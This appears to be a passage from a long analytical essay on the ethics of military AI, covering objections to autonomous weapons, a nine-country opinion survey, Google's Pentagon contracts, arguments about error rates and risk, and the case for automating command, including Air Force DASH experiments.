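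Sparrow objects to what an army expresses by its choice of means, so his objection applies even if the machine never errs. Some critics say that it makes no difference to the victims whether a missile comes from a robot, a remotely piloted drone or a helicopter with a crew. Sparrow can reply that mistreating a corpse is also wrong because of what it expresses, even though the corpse does not suffer.

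Sparrow admits that relying on convention makes his case "much weaker than critics might prefer". Conventions can change, since people may get used to a weapon or turn against it. Sparrow points out that people once widely regarded chemical weapons as a legitimate means of war. In the other direction, Finland, Poland and the three Baltic states gave notice in 2025 that they would leave the treaty banning anti-personnel mines. An army might also change what killing by machine expresses by showing, for instance, that it uses the machines to protect the civilians around the target. Above all, Sparrow has to be right about what people now think, which researchers can check.

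### The image of God and the burden of killing

Religious writers can base the objection on something firmer than convention. Pope Francis told G7 leaders in June 2024 that no machine should ever choose to take a human life. In National Review's *Machines Should Not Decide Who Dies in War* (2026), the Southern Baptist ethicist Andrew Walker starts from the verse in Genesis that forbids shedding human blood because God made people in his image. He argues that an enemy remains a morally responsible person, and that killing is justified only between people who are both accountable for what they do. He accepts AI that finds targets and analyses intelligence, but objects to the step from "assistance" to "authorization".

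Anyone who believes this can say that the army wrongs the sniper, whatever the public thinks. The belief will not persuade everyone, but in practice it leads to much the same rule as Asaro's secular argument and has the same difficulty with artillery.

Walker also wants humans to make the decision because he thinks soldiers need to feel the heavy psychological burden of taking a life in order to remain humane. The political theorist Elke Schwarz makes the point without the theology in *Humanity-Centric AI for Armed Conflict*, where she describes it as a uniquely human task "to weigh, and feel the weight, of a morally difficult decision". She goes further than Walker, because she thinks that even using AI to identify potential targets gives up part of this task, whether or not a person is in control.

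One could reply that it is strange to want soldiers to suffer. Walker himself mentions studies of drone operators with moral injuries, meaning lasting distress over what they have done. If the sniper will die either way, it is not obvious how he benefits from another person's distress.

The burden of killing protects potential future victims. Defenders of autonomous weapons often present them as more humane than soldiers, but *Crimes of Dispassion* argues that they dehumanize both their users and the people they kill, make killing more routine, and erode moral restraint. Even a faultless weapon might have these effects, because an army that never has to face what it does may become more willing to fight. The objection is still contingent, though, because it depends on how people will behave. It needs evidence about armies that automate killing, which philosophical argument cannot supply.

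### The Martens clause and public opinion

The Martens clause, a rule in the law of war, seems to give moral feeling legal force. It is named after Friedrich Martens, a Russian delegate to the 1899 Hague peace conference, and states have repeated versions of it in later treaties. It provides that where no treaty covers a case, people are still protected by customary law, "the principles of humanity" and "the dictates of public conscience". Campaigners argue that no treaty deals specifically with autonomous weapons, and that the public conscience condemns them.

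Lawyers disagree about what the clause does. On the narrowest reading, it is only a reminder that an act is not lawful merely because no treaty forbids it. Others use it as a guide to interpreting existing rules. Public conscience could make a weapon unlawful by itself only on the broadest reading, and few governments would accept that strong feeling among voters binds their armed forces. Public conscience may also mean something more settled than the result of a poll. O'Connell's *Banning Autonomous Weapons* describes a view that security depends on legal principles that derive from fundamental moral ones and are not open to reinterpretation. Someone who holds this view would not abandon a principle because a poll showed that most people opposed it.

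Still, both the campaigners' use of the clause and Sparrow's argument from convention assume that most people find these weapons abhorrent. *Beyond Killer Robots* (Jungherr, Schlude and Rauchfleisch, 2026) reports the best test of this assumption so far, a survey of 9,000 adults, 1,000 in each of nine countries. The polling company Ipsos questioned them through its online panels between 28 January and 2 March 2026, with quotas for age, gender and region. The researchers registered their hypotheses beforehand.

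Respondents rated six military uses of AI from 1, "not at all appropriate", to 7, "completely appropriate". Three were non-lethal: analyzing satellite images to find supply routes, recommending evacuation routes, and controlling drones that disrupt enemy communications. In the other three, AI identifies targets for future air strikes, suggests attacks during combat, or runs a defense system that detects and destroys enemy units "without human intervention". Respondents also reported how far they agreed that machines should never make decisions about life and death without human control. The table gives the average answers for four of the six uses and for that statement.

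| Country | Analyse satellite images | Identify air-strike targets | Suggest attacks in combat | Destroy enemy units without human intervention | Agree: never without human control |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| China | 5.50 | 5.41 | 5.40 | 4.98 | 5.49 |
| Finland | 5.04 | 4.93 | 4.58 | 4.22 | 6.12 |
| France | 5.39 | 5.03 | 4.93 | 4.42 | 6.12 |
| Germany | 5.33 | 4.92 | 4.80 | 4.15 | 6.17 |
| Italy | 5.19 | 5.04 | 4.93 | 4.65 | 6.14 |
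| Spain | 5.30 | 5.22 | 5.12 | 4.87 | 6.09 |
| Taiwan | 5.40 | 5.38 | 5.28 | 5.06 | 5.71 |
| United Kingdom | 5.08 | 4.67 | 4.45 | 3.89 | 6.13 |
| United States | 5.22 | 4.85 | 4.83 | 4.31 | 6.05 |

In all nine countries, people on average preferred the non-lethal uses and liked the autonomous weapon least. Among the lethal uses, support fell as the machine took over more of the decision. The autonomous weapon averaged below 4, the middle of the scale, only in the United Kingdom. (Jungherr and colleagues give the midpoint as 3.5, but on a scale from 1 to 7 it is 4.) These scores look more like unease than revulsion. They don't support rejecting all military AI, since every other use averaged above 4 in every country.

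The last column is harder to reconcile with the rest. Respondents agreed strongly that machines should never decide about life and death without human control, yet many gave a passing mark to a system that destroys enemy units without human involvement. The wording may explain part of this, since the question described a defense system and "enemy units" could suggest vehicles more than people. Jungherr and colleagues expect that a question about an offensive weapon would have shown a stronger link between moral opposition and low support. Respondents may also have assumed that an officer had switched the system on and could switch it off, and counted that as control. Or they may apply their principle loosely when a specific weapon sounds useful.

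The averages may also slightly overstate support for the weapons. About 1,100 of the 9,000 respondents rated none of the six uses, mostly because they chose "cannot assess", and those people tended to be more opposed to lethal autonomy on principle. The survey also did not cover Ukraine, Russia or Israel, where people have closer experience of such weapons.

Jungherr and colleagues also found that moral opposition to lethal autonomy hardly predicted attitudes to the six uses overall, though it was associated with lower ratings for the autonomous weapon. Even for that weapon, a belief that AI benefits society was about four times as strong a predictor of support. Surprisingly, people who worried more about AI's risks were slightly more favorable to its military use. They may think their own country needs a technology this dangerous, although the survey cannot establish that.

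Sparrow's argument from convention depends on a widely shared understanding that sending a machine to kill is disrespectful. These answers make it doubtful that such an understanding exists in a form clear enough to settle the matter, and they make the Martens clause a weak basis for claiming that the law already forbids autonomous weapons. Campaigners have better evidence for the more modest demand that a human keep control over decisions to kill. On average, people in each of the nine countries, including China, agreed with that requirement, and a government that wrote it into law could expect public approval.

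## The case against rejecting military AI outright

Respondents to a survey by Jungherr and colleagues were on average comfortable with an army using AI to study satellite images. Some engineers who could build such software have refused to, because they think their employer should have nothing to do with war. An argument against such a broad refusal may not work against a narrower one, so it helps to know what people have refused.

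### Google and Project Maven

The Pentagon launched Project Maven in April 2017 to apply machine learning to drone video, and Google became a contractor. ICRAC's *Open Letter in Support of Google Employees and Tech Workers*, from researchers who campaign against autonomous weapons, describes software that labelled objects of interest for human analysts. The software was a decision-support system used to find targets. By early April 2018, more than 3,100 employees had signed a letter to Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, stating that "Google should not be in the business of war". According to The Washington Times (2018), they wanted Google to cancel the project and promise that neither it nor its contractors would ever build warfare technology. More than a dozen employees resigned, as Asaro noted in an article supporting them, and Google decided not to renew the contract.

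That June Google published principles ruling out AI for weapons and other technology whose main purpose is to injure people or directly facilitate injury. It also promised to keep working with armed forces on cybersecurity, training, recruitment, veterans' healthcare, and search and rescue. So Google rejected AI weapons but not military AI as a whole. The employees had arguably asked for more, since "warfare technology" could include a lot of technology that never directly injures anyone.

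The pledge lasted less than seven years. Google dropped it in February 2025, and two of its executives justified the change in Google's *Responsible AI* by saying that there was a global competition for leadership in AI and that democracies should lead. In April 2026 the company agreed to let the Pentagon use its Gemini models on classified networks for "any lawful government purpose", according to Tom's Hardware's *Google signs classified Pentagon AI deal*. Google still turns down some weapons work, though it no longer has a public rule against it. In February 2026, after an internal ethics review, it withdrew from a $100 million Pentagon contest to build voice-controlled drone swarms.

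Close to 600 employees signed a letter against the 2026 deal, but this time Google did not give way. Nolan (2026) reports in *Employee revolt once forced Google to back off on military contracts* that the agreement says Gemini "should not be used for" autonomous weapons without appropriate human oversight, but that experts find nothing in it that obliges the Pentagon to comply. Space War quotes one organizer of the protest who wanted Google to "reject classified workloads entirely for now". The words "for now" make this objection conditional. Biddle (2026) reports in *Google DeepMind Engineer Resigns in Protest of Pentagon Contract* that Sofia Liguori, a research engineer at Google DeepMind, resigned in October over the company's military contracts.

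After Google left Project Maven in 2018, other companies continued the work, and the Maven software that US forces used in Iran grew out of it.

### Fewer wrongful deaths

The best-known argument against refusing AI weapons comes from a roboticist at Georgia Tech. Ronald Arkin, in *The Case for Ethical Autonomy in Unmanned Systems*, argues that machines could one day behave more ethically in battle than soldiers do. His reasoning runs roughly as follows:

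1. Soldiers sometimes kill people they have no right to kill, often out of fear, anger or a wish for revenge.
2. A machine has none of these feelings. It also has no need to protect itself, so it can hold its fire until it is surer of the target.
3. Engineers will therefore eventually be able to build machines that obey the laws of war better than soldiers do.
4. If armies are going to fight anyway, they should use the means that kills fewer people wrongfully.
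5. So refusing to develop such machines would cost innocent lives.

Arkin cites a 2006 surgeon general's report on American troops in Iraq, which he thinks shows that respect for non-combatants' lives was lagging. In *Question autonomous systems is not why but how*, he writes that he does not expect machines ever to be perfectly ethical. In a 2013 essay for The World, he also states his assumptions that war is inevitable and that armies will eventually use autonomous systems in it. Pacifists would reject the first assumption, and campaigners for a ban are trying to prevent the second from coming true.

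A frightened guard at a checkpoint may die if he waits to find out whether a driver is a suicide bomber or has bad brakes. A machine could let the car come closer. If the driver is a bomber, the army loses some equipment, and Riesen (2022) writes in *The Moral Case for the Development of Autonomous Weapon Systems* that this loss "poses zero direct moral cost". Riesen concludes that we could require machines to be more certain of their targets than we can ask soldiers to be, and to use non-lethal methods that would be too dangerous for soldiers to try. He mentions John Canning's hope for a machine that attacks weapons instead of the people holding them. Such a machine would disarm a civilian who carries a rifle for protection instead of killing him.

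Deptula, a retired US Air Force general, writes in *An Operational Perspective on the Ethics of the Use of Autonomous Weapons* that hunger, lack of sleep and time pressure also distort human decisions. When he commanded the force that policed the no-fly zone over northern Iraq, the Iraqi military had placed air-defense weapons close to sites that the laws of war protect, and explosive bombs would have damaged those sites too. Deptula had his forces drop inert bombs, which contain no explosive and destroy only what they hit. He expects AI to make weapons even more accurate, so that armies can use smaller explosives or none.

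But people chose the targets in northern Iraq, so the example shows the value of accuracy, which an army can have without letting a machine select targets. Remote control would also take the checkpoint guard out of danger, and Riesen concedes that his point about non-lethal methods applies equally to remote control. Arkin's machine compares well with a frightened soldier, but it would have to outperform a rested operator who sees through the same sensors and is in no danger, which is harder.

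Nobody has yet shown that it would. In *The evitability of autonomous robot warfare* (2012), the computer scientist Noel Sharkey called for a ban on autonomous lethal targeting by free-ranging robots and attributed misunderstandings of AI's abilities partly to a "mythical narrative". Machines have since become far better at recognizing objects, but they may still misjudge what those objects mean. Sparrow separates this problem from perception in his replies to Arkin. Filler gives the example of an algorithm that has learned in cities which behavior is hostile, when the same behavior may be ordinary in the countryside. The army would then be killing farmers even though the software was working as its makers intended.

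*Reliability Standards for (Autonomous) Weapons* objects that critics treat reliability as a simple measure. The objection is fair, but it also applies to defenders of military AI. Calling a weapon "more reliable than soldiers" means little until someone specifies the task, the place and the enemy, who will try to fool the machine.

Hitoshi Nasu and Christopher Korpela, two academics at West Point, point out in the Council on Foreign Relations' *Stop the “Stop the Killer Robot” Debate* that the law already forbids weapons that behave unpredictably, so a ban on those grounds would add nothing. They want engineers to fix the faults. Their answer does not address someone who wants to see the evidence before any army uses the weapon, and Arkin himself is close to that position. He has written that he would not be averse to a ban if the machines failed to reduce civilian casualties, and that a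 moratorium is better for now. His argument is a good reason to do the research, but it does not yet justify using the machines in war.

### Lower error rates and more strikes

Even proof that a machine had a lower error rate would not show that it saved lives, because armies may also use it more. Suppose an army carries out 100 strikes in a month and 10% of them are wrongful, meaning that they hit people or places it had no right to attack. The army then buys software that finds targets faster and identifies them better. The next month it carries out 500 strikes, of which 4% are wrongful. Wrongful strikes have doubled from 10 to 20, although the error rate has fallen by more than half.

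If the army had kept to 100 strikes, the software would have reduced the wrongful ones from 10 to 4. The other 16 come from the 400 additional strikes. With these figures, the better software leads to fewer wrongful strikes only if the army carries out fewer than 250 strikes in total.

The numbers are invented, but a large increase in strikes is plausible. If Maven let American forces in Iran hit ten times as many targets a day as they could before, their error rate would have had to fall by 90% to keep the number of wrongful strikes the same.

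A defender of the software could reply that 384 of the extra strikes were lawful and may have shortened the war. Deptula argues that the side that targets faster can end a conflict sooner, with fewer casualties on both sides. The extra strikes may also have replaced something worse, such as shelling a town for a week. Either could be true, but the case for the software would then depend on what the extra strikes achieved, which its error rate does not measure.

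Drones have already raised this problem. Olsthoorn (2022) accepts in *Killing from a Safe Distance* that they may kill fewer civilians than crewed aircraft would in the same circumstances. But governments have used drones where they would not have sent crewed aircraft, such as for targeted killings in Pakistan and Yemen. If the alternative was not to strike at all, using a drone caused more civilian deaths.

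Simpson and Müller defend autonomous weapons by asking how they redistribute risk, not by adding up lives. Even they would probably object to the army in the example, because someone who lives near its targets is in more danger than before, although each missile is less likely to be a mistake.

### Sparing soldiers needless risk

Bradley Strawser's "Moral Predators" (2010) bases its case for drones on an army's duty to its own people. Under his principle of unnecessary risk, which Olsthoorn quotes in full, anyone who orders another person to do something good must not expose that person to a risk of death unless taking the risk helps achieve the goal in a way that safer means cannot. For example, few of us would order a technician to defuse a bomb by hand if a robot could do it as well. Strawser adds the factual premise that drones can often do the work of crewed aircraft without a significant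 loss of capability, and concludes that an army acting justly must use drones in those cases. He sees them as continuing a long history of moving the warrior farther from the enemy, as 1000-Word Philosophy's *The Ethics of Drone Strikes* (2014) notes.

Michael Walzer, who wrote the best-known modern book on just war, holds that soldiers should accept some risk to themselves to spare civilians. In the 1999 Kosovo war about 500 civilians died and NATO lost nobody, and the military ethicist Martin Cook said the bombing would have been more precise if the aircraft had flown lower. Olsthoorn doubts that militaries using drones have to choose between protecting their soldiers and sparing civilians in this way, because a drone can fly low and slowly without endangering a pilot. Giving up drones to prove one's courage might then leave both soldiers and civilians worse off.

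None of this yet supports autonomous weapons. Strawser declined to extend his principle to them because he thought the principled objections were strong enough to override it. He later co-wrote, with Purves and Jenkins, the paper about killing for the right reasons. Also, a drone pilot in Nevada is already out of the enemy's reach, so taking the pilot out of the decision saves few soldiers' lives.

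Riesen replies that people who kill by remote control face risks other than death. They may suffer from guilt, depression and post-traumatic stress, and he thinks armies should also spare them unnecessary psychological and moral risk, including the risk of being to blame for a wrongful death. He argues that an army would have strong moral reasons to use an autonomous weapon once it obeys the laws of war as well as the average human-controlled system does. This is a lower standard than Arkin's, since the machine only has to match people.

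In one thought experiment, Riesen imagines a possible drone strike on a house containing three terrorists and three civilians. Either one commander decides whether to strike, or a panel of eleven ethicists, civilians and commanders votes in secret. Riesen prefers the panel even if it is no more likely to be right, because each member would carry less guilt if the decision were wrong. He compares guilt to pain, and argues that a hundred people each in slight pain is better than one person in agony. Autonomous weapons would similarly spread the blame for mistakes among designers, testers and regulators.

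Spreading blame across many people is a strange thing to want, because families who ask who killed their relatives would get a list of people who were each slightly to blame. People who expect only a small share of the blame may also take less care. Riesen accepts that this could affect a drone pilot, but answers that it cannot affect a machine. It could still affect the testers and regulators, and if the machine decides alone, civilians depend on the care those people took.

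The more serious objection to Strawser and Riesen is that governments may fight more readily if they risk no soldiers. Riesen replies that this is an empirical claim, and that it applies to every technology that makes war safer for one side. Wood (2022) observes in *Autonomous Weapons Systems and Force Short of War* that the United States could conquer Barbados with hardly any losses but does not, so something other than casualties must be holding it back. Russia has suffered enormous casualties in Ukraine and goes on fighting. He also argues that if it is wrong to make war safer for one's own soldiers, it is wrong to give them body armor and field hospitals.

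Wood also thinks that some wars should be more likely. In 1994 outside powers let at least half a million people die in the Rwandan genocide, and he blames their inaction on the deaths of nineteen American servicemen in Somalia the year before. Autonomous weapons could have let those powers intervene without risking their soldiers' lives.

Wood's example of Rwanda works against his other examples. If nineteen deaths were enough to keep the United States from intervening when it should have, the fear of casualties can presumably also keep governments out of wars they should not fight. Barbados and Ukraine are extreme cases, and the effect would appear between them, where a government has some reason to attack but is unsure whether voters will accept the losses. The strikes in Pakistan and Yemen look like such cases. Wood is right that body armor raises the same question, but body armor reduces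 soldiers' deaths a little, while a force of machines could nearly eliminate them.

*The Automation of Authority* reports a stricter view from the political theorist Heather Roff. She argues that even a war of self-defence fails the test of proportionality if the defender plans to use lethal autonomous systems, partly because of their likely effect on how the war ends. This is hard to accept for a country that is being invaded and has nothing else to fight with. The worry about easier wars seems to bear more on who may order the use of autonomous weapons, and with whose consent, than on whether any army may own them.

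### What a blanket refusal would give up

Rejecting all military AI would mean rejecting systems that hardly anyone objects to. Israel's Iron Dome, which shoots down incoming rockets, has a fully autonomous mode. Robots can search for buried mines. Deptula quotes a summary from the UN talks that lists other uses meant to protect civilians, such as munitions that deactivate themselves and systems that make soldiers more aware of civilians nearby. Nasu and Korpela describe sensors that could suspend an attack when they detect civilians.

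Rejecting a whole category makes sense only if the objection applies to everything in it, or if allowing the harmless members would lead to allowing the harmful ones. The usual objections to military AI do not apply to a robot that finds mines, or to shooting down a rocket, since a rocket has no dignity and cannot surrender. So someone who rejects all military AI must either accept leaving a city without its missile defence or make an exception. Rejecting only AI weapons would allow the mine-finding robot but would still rule out the missile defence unless an exception were made.

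The critic's best answer is that the harmless uses lead to harmful ones. Software that recognizes civilians in order to spare them can also be used to kill them. It is easy to copy, so it may spread to armed groups that could never run a missile-defence battery but can fit a camera and a small computer to a commercial drone. The weapons themselves might also spread if states followed Wood's suggestion and sent advanced autonomous weapons to a country under attack, to help it without sending troops. The donors would then have limited control over where the weapons went after the war.

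This is a good reason to guard the software, restrict exports, and think hard before building cheap weapons that hunt people. It is a weaker reason for one army to give up military AI, because armed groups can get much of what they need from civilian products whatever that army does. Missile defence would also be among the last uses to give up, since armed groups fire rockets at cities.

The worry about harmless uses is stronger for a company than for a state. A government can choose to buy only interceptors, but a company that supplies a general-purpose model for any lawful use can't choose among those uses, and on classified networks its staff may never learn what the model did. Nolan quotes a post in which Alex Turner, a research scientist at DeepMind, complained that "Google affirms it can't veto usage". If the company can't allow mine clearance while blocking target selection, an engineer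 who objects only to target selection may reasonably refuse to work on either.

### Leaving the field to less scrupulous forces

Defenders of military AI often argue that refusing it would hand an advantage to worse people. Set out in steps:

1. Russia, China and others will build AI weapons whatever democracies do.
2. An army without such weapons will be less able to deter or defeat an army that has them.
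3. A government has a duty to protect its citizens.
4. The forces that would gain from its restraint care less about the laws of war.
5. So a democracy that abstains fails its own citizens and exposes more people to unlawful violence.

Deptula thinks "opting out" is about as realistic as giving up combat aircraft. He also cites speed, the main argument for automating command. Nasu and Korpela add that a treaty binds only the states that join it, and they expect many of the states investing most in the technology not to join. *The Ethics of Acquiring Disruptive Military Technologies* (2020) argues from duty and describes leaving citizens vulnerable as "its own kind of moral failure".

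The obvious objection to the argument from unequal restraint is that an act does not become right because somebody else will do it. A state may not torture prisoners just because its enemy does, even if the enemy learns useful things that way. The argument therefore fails against the view that letting a machine choose whom to kill is wrong in itself, because it assumes that using the weapons is permissible and shows only that abstaining has disadvantages. Those disadvantages do matter if the objection is that the weapons are risky, because being defeated is risky too.

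Some of the factual premises are also less secure than they look. Deptula concedes that autonomous weapons could set off an arms race or make crises less stable, though he trusts deterrence more than treaties to prevent this. If each government builds the weapons because it expects the others to, they may all end up armed without being any safer. Most governments also believe that they are the scrupulous ones. An army could use AI for intelligence and missile defence while still requiring a person to approve every strike on people. It might lose some advantage this way, but much less than Deptula's comparison with giving up aircraft suggests.

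The Google employees had already heard a commercial version of the argument in 2018. They wrote, according to Common Dreams (2018), that Microsoft and Amazon's participation "doesn't make this any less risky for Google", which is an answer about Google's reputation. They could have given a moral answer, that people are responsible first for what they do themselves, and that an engineer who quits is not to blame for what her replacement builds. But her refusal may not save anyone, and if saving people was her purpose, she has to consider whether she could have done more good by staying and arguing for limits.

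### Which refusals survive

It is very hard for a state to defend rejecting all military AI. Mine clearance and missile defence are enough to defeat that position, without the disputed claims about robots that outperform soldiers. A pacifist could still hold it, since most of the arguments against it assume that some wars are just or that war will happen anyway, but the pacifist's objection is to war itself and applies equally to all weapons.

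A permanent rejection of all AI weapons is only slightly easier to defend. It would also rule out missile defence, and if it is based on the unreliability of present machines, more reliable ones would undermine it. Arkin's argument does not count against a moratorium until the evidence is in, and he supports one. Riesen opposes a ban for now and wants research to continue, but he explicitly does not claim that armies should use the weapons, all things considered.

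The case against rejecting military AI outright is also compatible with a ban on autonomous weapons that target people, because such a ban would permit Iron Dome and the mine-clearing robot. Supporters of the ban still have to say what they would do if the banned weapons were proved to kill far fewer civilians, in total and not just per strike. Purves and colleagues might then accept the weapons, while others who object in principle can answer that some things are wrong even when they save lives.

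Individuals and companies are freer than governments to refuse military AI, because they do not have a government's duty to defend a population. Strawser's principle also covers only just military action, and an engineer whose employer has agreed to any lawful use cannot choose which wars her work will serve. She can decline the work without believing that every army should give up AI. Companies can also refuse particular uses rather than all military work. Anthropic, for example, supplied the Pentagon with AI but would not agree to its use in fully autonomous weapons.

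## The case for automating command and its risks

Most arguments for military AI leave a person to decide whether to attack. Supporters of command automation think an army will lose some battles if it waits for that person's decision, because the enemy's machines will act first.

They usually explain this with the OODA loop (observe, orient, decide, act), a model of combat that the American fighter pilot John Boyd developed. In the attack on the rocket launcher, observing and orienting cover everything from finding the truck to working out what it is about to do. An officer then decides, an aircraft acts, and the loop starts over. A force that completes the loop faster than its enemy keeps changing the situation before the enemy has understood it, so the enemy responds to conditions that no longer exist.

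AI doesn't shorten every step equally. Suppose observing and orienting take 60 seconds, an officer takes 30 to decide, and acting takes 10, for a total of 100 seconds. Software that cuts the first two steps to one second in total shortens the loop to 41 seconds. Faster analysis can then save at most one more second. The officer's 30 seconds now make up nearly three quarters of the loop, and removing the officer would cut it to 11 seconds.

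The argument for automation has four premises and a conclusion:

1. The force with the faster loop wins.
2. If a person makes the decision, the loop cannot run faster than that person.
3. Some rivals will take the person out.
4. An army must not let those rivals defeat it.
5. So it must take the person out too.

An opinion essay in The Cipher Brief, a national-security publication, makes most of this argument, first about computer security. According to an industry tracker, the average time between the disclosure of a software flaw and the first known attack using it fell below a year around 2021, below a month in 2025 and below a day in 2026. A defender who waits for a person to review every repair may be too late. But an army can usually undo a bad repair, unlike a strike. The essay supports autonomy only for certain decisions and considers neither full autonomy nor full human control a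 serious policy.

### Who wants faster command

The Pentagon's enthusiasm for speed is mainly about how fast the armed forces adopt AI, and does not amount to support for this argument. Pete Hegseth heads the US Department of War (2026), as the Trump administration calls the Defense Department. In a memorandum of 9 January he told its leaders that "speed wins" and that "the risks of not moving fast enough outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment". (Alignment is how reliably an AI system does what people intend.) He wants the armed forces to have the latest commercial models within 30 days of public release, and he set up a board that can waive rules that slow this down. Of the memorandum's seven leading projects, the closest to command automation is Agent Network, which is to develop AI agents for battle management and decision support "from campaign planning to kill chain execution". Hegseth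 does not say that the agents should approve strikes.

The name of the planned Autonomous Warfare Command also suggests more automation than the plan contains, since people would run the command. Hegseth announced it on 30 September as the military's 12th combatant command (Peniston, 2026, *Hegseth plans 'Autonomous Warfare Command'*). A combatant command is a headquarters that directs forces from several services. This one would put the military's scattered drone efforts under a single four-star officer (Vincent, 2026, *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command*). Its approved mission is to work with industry to build and sustain large numbers of affordable uncrewed systems. The Pentagon wants it to begin operating by 1 October 2027, but Congress must authorize any new combatant command. One officer cannot approve every target for a thousand drones,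 so buying drones in such numbers makes it harder to keep a person involved in each decision.

Hill and Gerras, two professors at the US Army War College, defend command automation more directly in *Lucy in the Chocolate Factory*. They retell an episode of the television comedy *I Love Lucy* in which Lucy and her friend Ethel have to wrap chocolates on a conveyor belt. When the belt speeds up, Lucy and Ethel fall behind and hide the unwrapped chocolates in their mouths, hats and clothes. The supervisor sees no unwrapped chocolates and orders the belt to run faster.

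Hill and Gerras expect much the same from officers who must approve a stream of machine-generated decisions. Some will approve them in batches, accept them without checking, or change the software's settings so that fewer decisions reach them. Each shortcut keeps a person formally in the loop while the machine decides, and may disrupt other parts of the system that depend on the officer following procedure. Hill and Gerras conclude, with regret, that AI able to make lethal decisions without human intervention is probably inevitable.

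Sebastian Elbaum and Jonathan Panter reached a similar conclusion in *Foreign Affairs* in December 2024, calling human control a dangerous illusion. They argued that even the best-trained operators often cannot supervise the models in today's autonomous weapons, and that plans to use such weapons at massive scale leave no room for people to intervene meaningfully.

If officers cannot judge targets as fast as software supplies them, an army can take the officers out of the decision or have the software supply fewer targets. Taking the officers out is necessary only if slower armies lose to faster ones.

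### What the Air Force measured

The best public figures on speed come from the US Air Force, which has run a series of two-week experiments in Las Vegas called the Decision Advantage Sprint for Human-Machine Teaming (DASH). Programmers watch battle managers, the officers who direct aircraft and weapons during a fight, and build tools for them. The Air Force then compares the crews' work with and without the tools.

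In the DASH 2 experiment in July 2025, seven teams built software to choose the best weapon for a target that someone had already identified. The Department of War's *Air Force Experiments With AI, Boosts Battle Management Speed, Accuracy* reports that the software answered in under ten seconds, produced 30 times as many options as people working alone, and was about as accurate. Major General Robert Claude gave a less favorable account in Breaking Defense's *Air Force AI writes battle plans faster than humans can* (2025). People produced three plans in about 16 minutes and the software produced ten in about eight seconds, which makes it 400 times as fast per plan. But some of the software's plans would not have worked, and an officer in a hurry could easily miss subtle errors like theirs, such as choosing the wrong kind of sensor for the weather.

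DASH 3 required more complete plans, including details such as routes, fuel, timing and supporting aircraft. Henley reports in *Human-machine teaming in battle management*, an Air Force account, that the software took less than a minute, while people took about 19 minutes. Of the best system's plans, 97% were viable and tactically valid, compared with 48% of the plans people made. These figures are striking, but experts would want to know more about them. The organizers saw no hallucinations (outputs an AI system has made up), which Breaking Defense (2026) contrasted with the subtle errors in earlier tests.

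The comparison probably makes the software look better than it is. It compares the best of several systems with typical human performance, and Henley does not give the other systems' scores or the number of plans. The simulation could not fully represent weather, which had caused problems for the software in DASH 2, so the organizers introduced effects such as closed airfields by hand. One American lieutenant who took part described some outputs as "about 80% solutions" and a good place to start. Practice may also have improved the results with the software, since ExecutiveGov reports that crews first worked through a scenario without the new tools and then through a similar one with them.

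The Air Force combined tools from the earlier experiments in May 2026. A captain said his team could now do five or six tasks in the 50 minutes to an hour it had once needed for one (Henley, *Space Force integrates with Air Force in AI sprint*). Colonel John Ohlund, who directs the program, told DefenseScoop that the results were still being analyzed (*Air Force, Space Force combine multiple AI tools*). The Air Force's account of a later sprint, Henley's *DAF accelerates joint C2 with AI, Space Force integration*, gives no figures for speed or validity. In it, Ohlund says the program is moving toward ambiguous problems with no perfect answer. Evidence of how a machine commander performs would be most useful for those problems.

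In all these experiments a person still chose the plan, which took little time. Suppose a crew takes 19 minutes to write plans and two minutes to choose one. If software writes the plans in one minute, the total falls from 21 minutes to three. Removing the person would save only two minutes more. Nearly all the gain comes from automating the drafting, which someone who insists on human control can also accept. Three minutes may still be too slow against an enemy that needs one, depending on what the two sides are fighting over.

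### Ten seconds or six hours

A missile that is 10 km away and closing at 1 km per second arrives in ten seconds. If the radar needs two seconds to confirm the missile's track and the interceptor needs four to reach it, a sailor has four seconds to understand the screen and press a button. The argument that machines must act because humans are too slow is right in this case, and navies accepted it decades ago when they adopted guns such as the Phalanx. The ship's captain can still make the important decision beforehand by checking what else is in the area and switching the gun to automatic.

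Suppose an army spends six hours planning to bomb a headquarters building. A ten-minute human review adds less than 3% to that time, and the building will still be there. People are slower than machines, but in this case that is no reason to skip the review.

The difficult cases lie between these two. For example, a rocket launcher may drive off in five minutes, or fifty drones may attack an airfield at once. An officer can often decide in advance which kinds of target to attack, where and for how long, and the machine can then act quickly within those limits. The officer's speed matters only when the decision depends on something nobody could have known before the fight began, such as whether a bus has just stopped beside the launcher, and that may also be when judgment matters most.

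In *The Triage Trap*, Talbert (2026), a US Army Reserve officer and data scientist, makes a similar distinction. He thinks machines may need to act faster than people in missile defense and against swarms, while deliberate strikes should keep some friction. Speed can be risky even in defense. He recalls that in 2003 Patriot crews in Iraq trusted the system's classification of threats over human observations that contradicted it, which contributed to the shooting down of two friendly aircraft.

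### Options that the commander never sees

An officer with plenty of time can still lose control of a deliberate strike if software has already removed the alternatives. Talbert calls this the triage trap. With automation bias, the officer can still see the other possible targets, but in the triage trap the software shows only one. Telling the officer to be more skeptical does not restore the missing options, because the officer never learns that there were other targets or that the intelligence had another explanation.

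DASH 2 shows how the trap could arise without anyone intending it. Two companies' tools each produced more than 6,000 solutions to about 20 problems in an hour, or roughly 300 per problem. No commander can compare 300 ways to attack a bridge, so the software or a junior officer has to shorten the list, and whoever decides how to shorten it makes part of the commander's decision.

Talbert saw a small version of this in a training exercise. His team, playing the enemy, used AI to watch a hotel's security cameras. A man from the other team left by a side door with his head down and in a simple disguise. The system gave that camera's video a low priority and ranked better matches elsewhere above it. An analyst rewound the video by hand and recognized the man's uneven walk only after another sensor suggested that he had left.

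Real enemies can do this on purpose. Talbert cites accounts, admittedly thin on detail, of Chinese exercises in the Gobi Desert in which decoy artillery drew one side's strikes while the real threats moved freely. That side lost about half its force, and acting faster would only have made it waste its missiles sooner. The first premise should therefore be that the faster force wins if it is also right about what it is attacking. An enemy that knows a machine chooses the targets will study how to mislead it.

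Talbert proposes that doctrine require targeting software to show rival explanations, other possible targets and its uncertainty. He would also have one person find a target and another approve it where staffing allows, hide the software's confidence score until the analyst has recorded a judgment, and make the person who authorizes a strike explain it in one sentence. These measures take time and staff, and soldiers under pressure may fall back on a stock sentence, but the measures would add little burden to a strike planned over hours.

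### What rivals will do

The third premise is a forecast, and the evidence for it is mixed. According to *Human-Machine Interaction and Human Agency in the Military Domain*, various reports indicate that Ukraine uses loitering munitions that strike without human approval in the last stage of flight. These drones can wait over an area before diving on a target. Other countries fighting for survival would probably do the same. But a drone that finishes an attack by itself does far less than software that decides which attacks a campaign needs.

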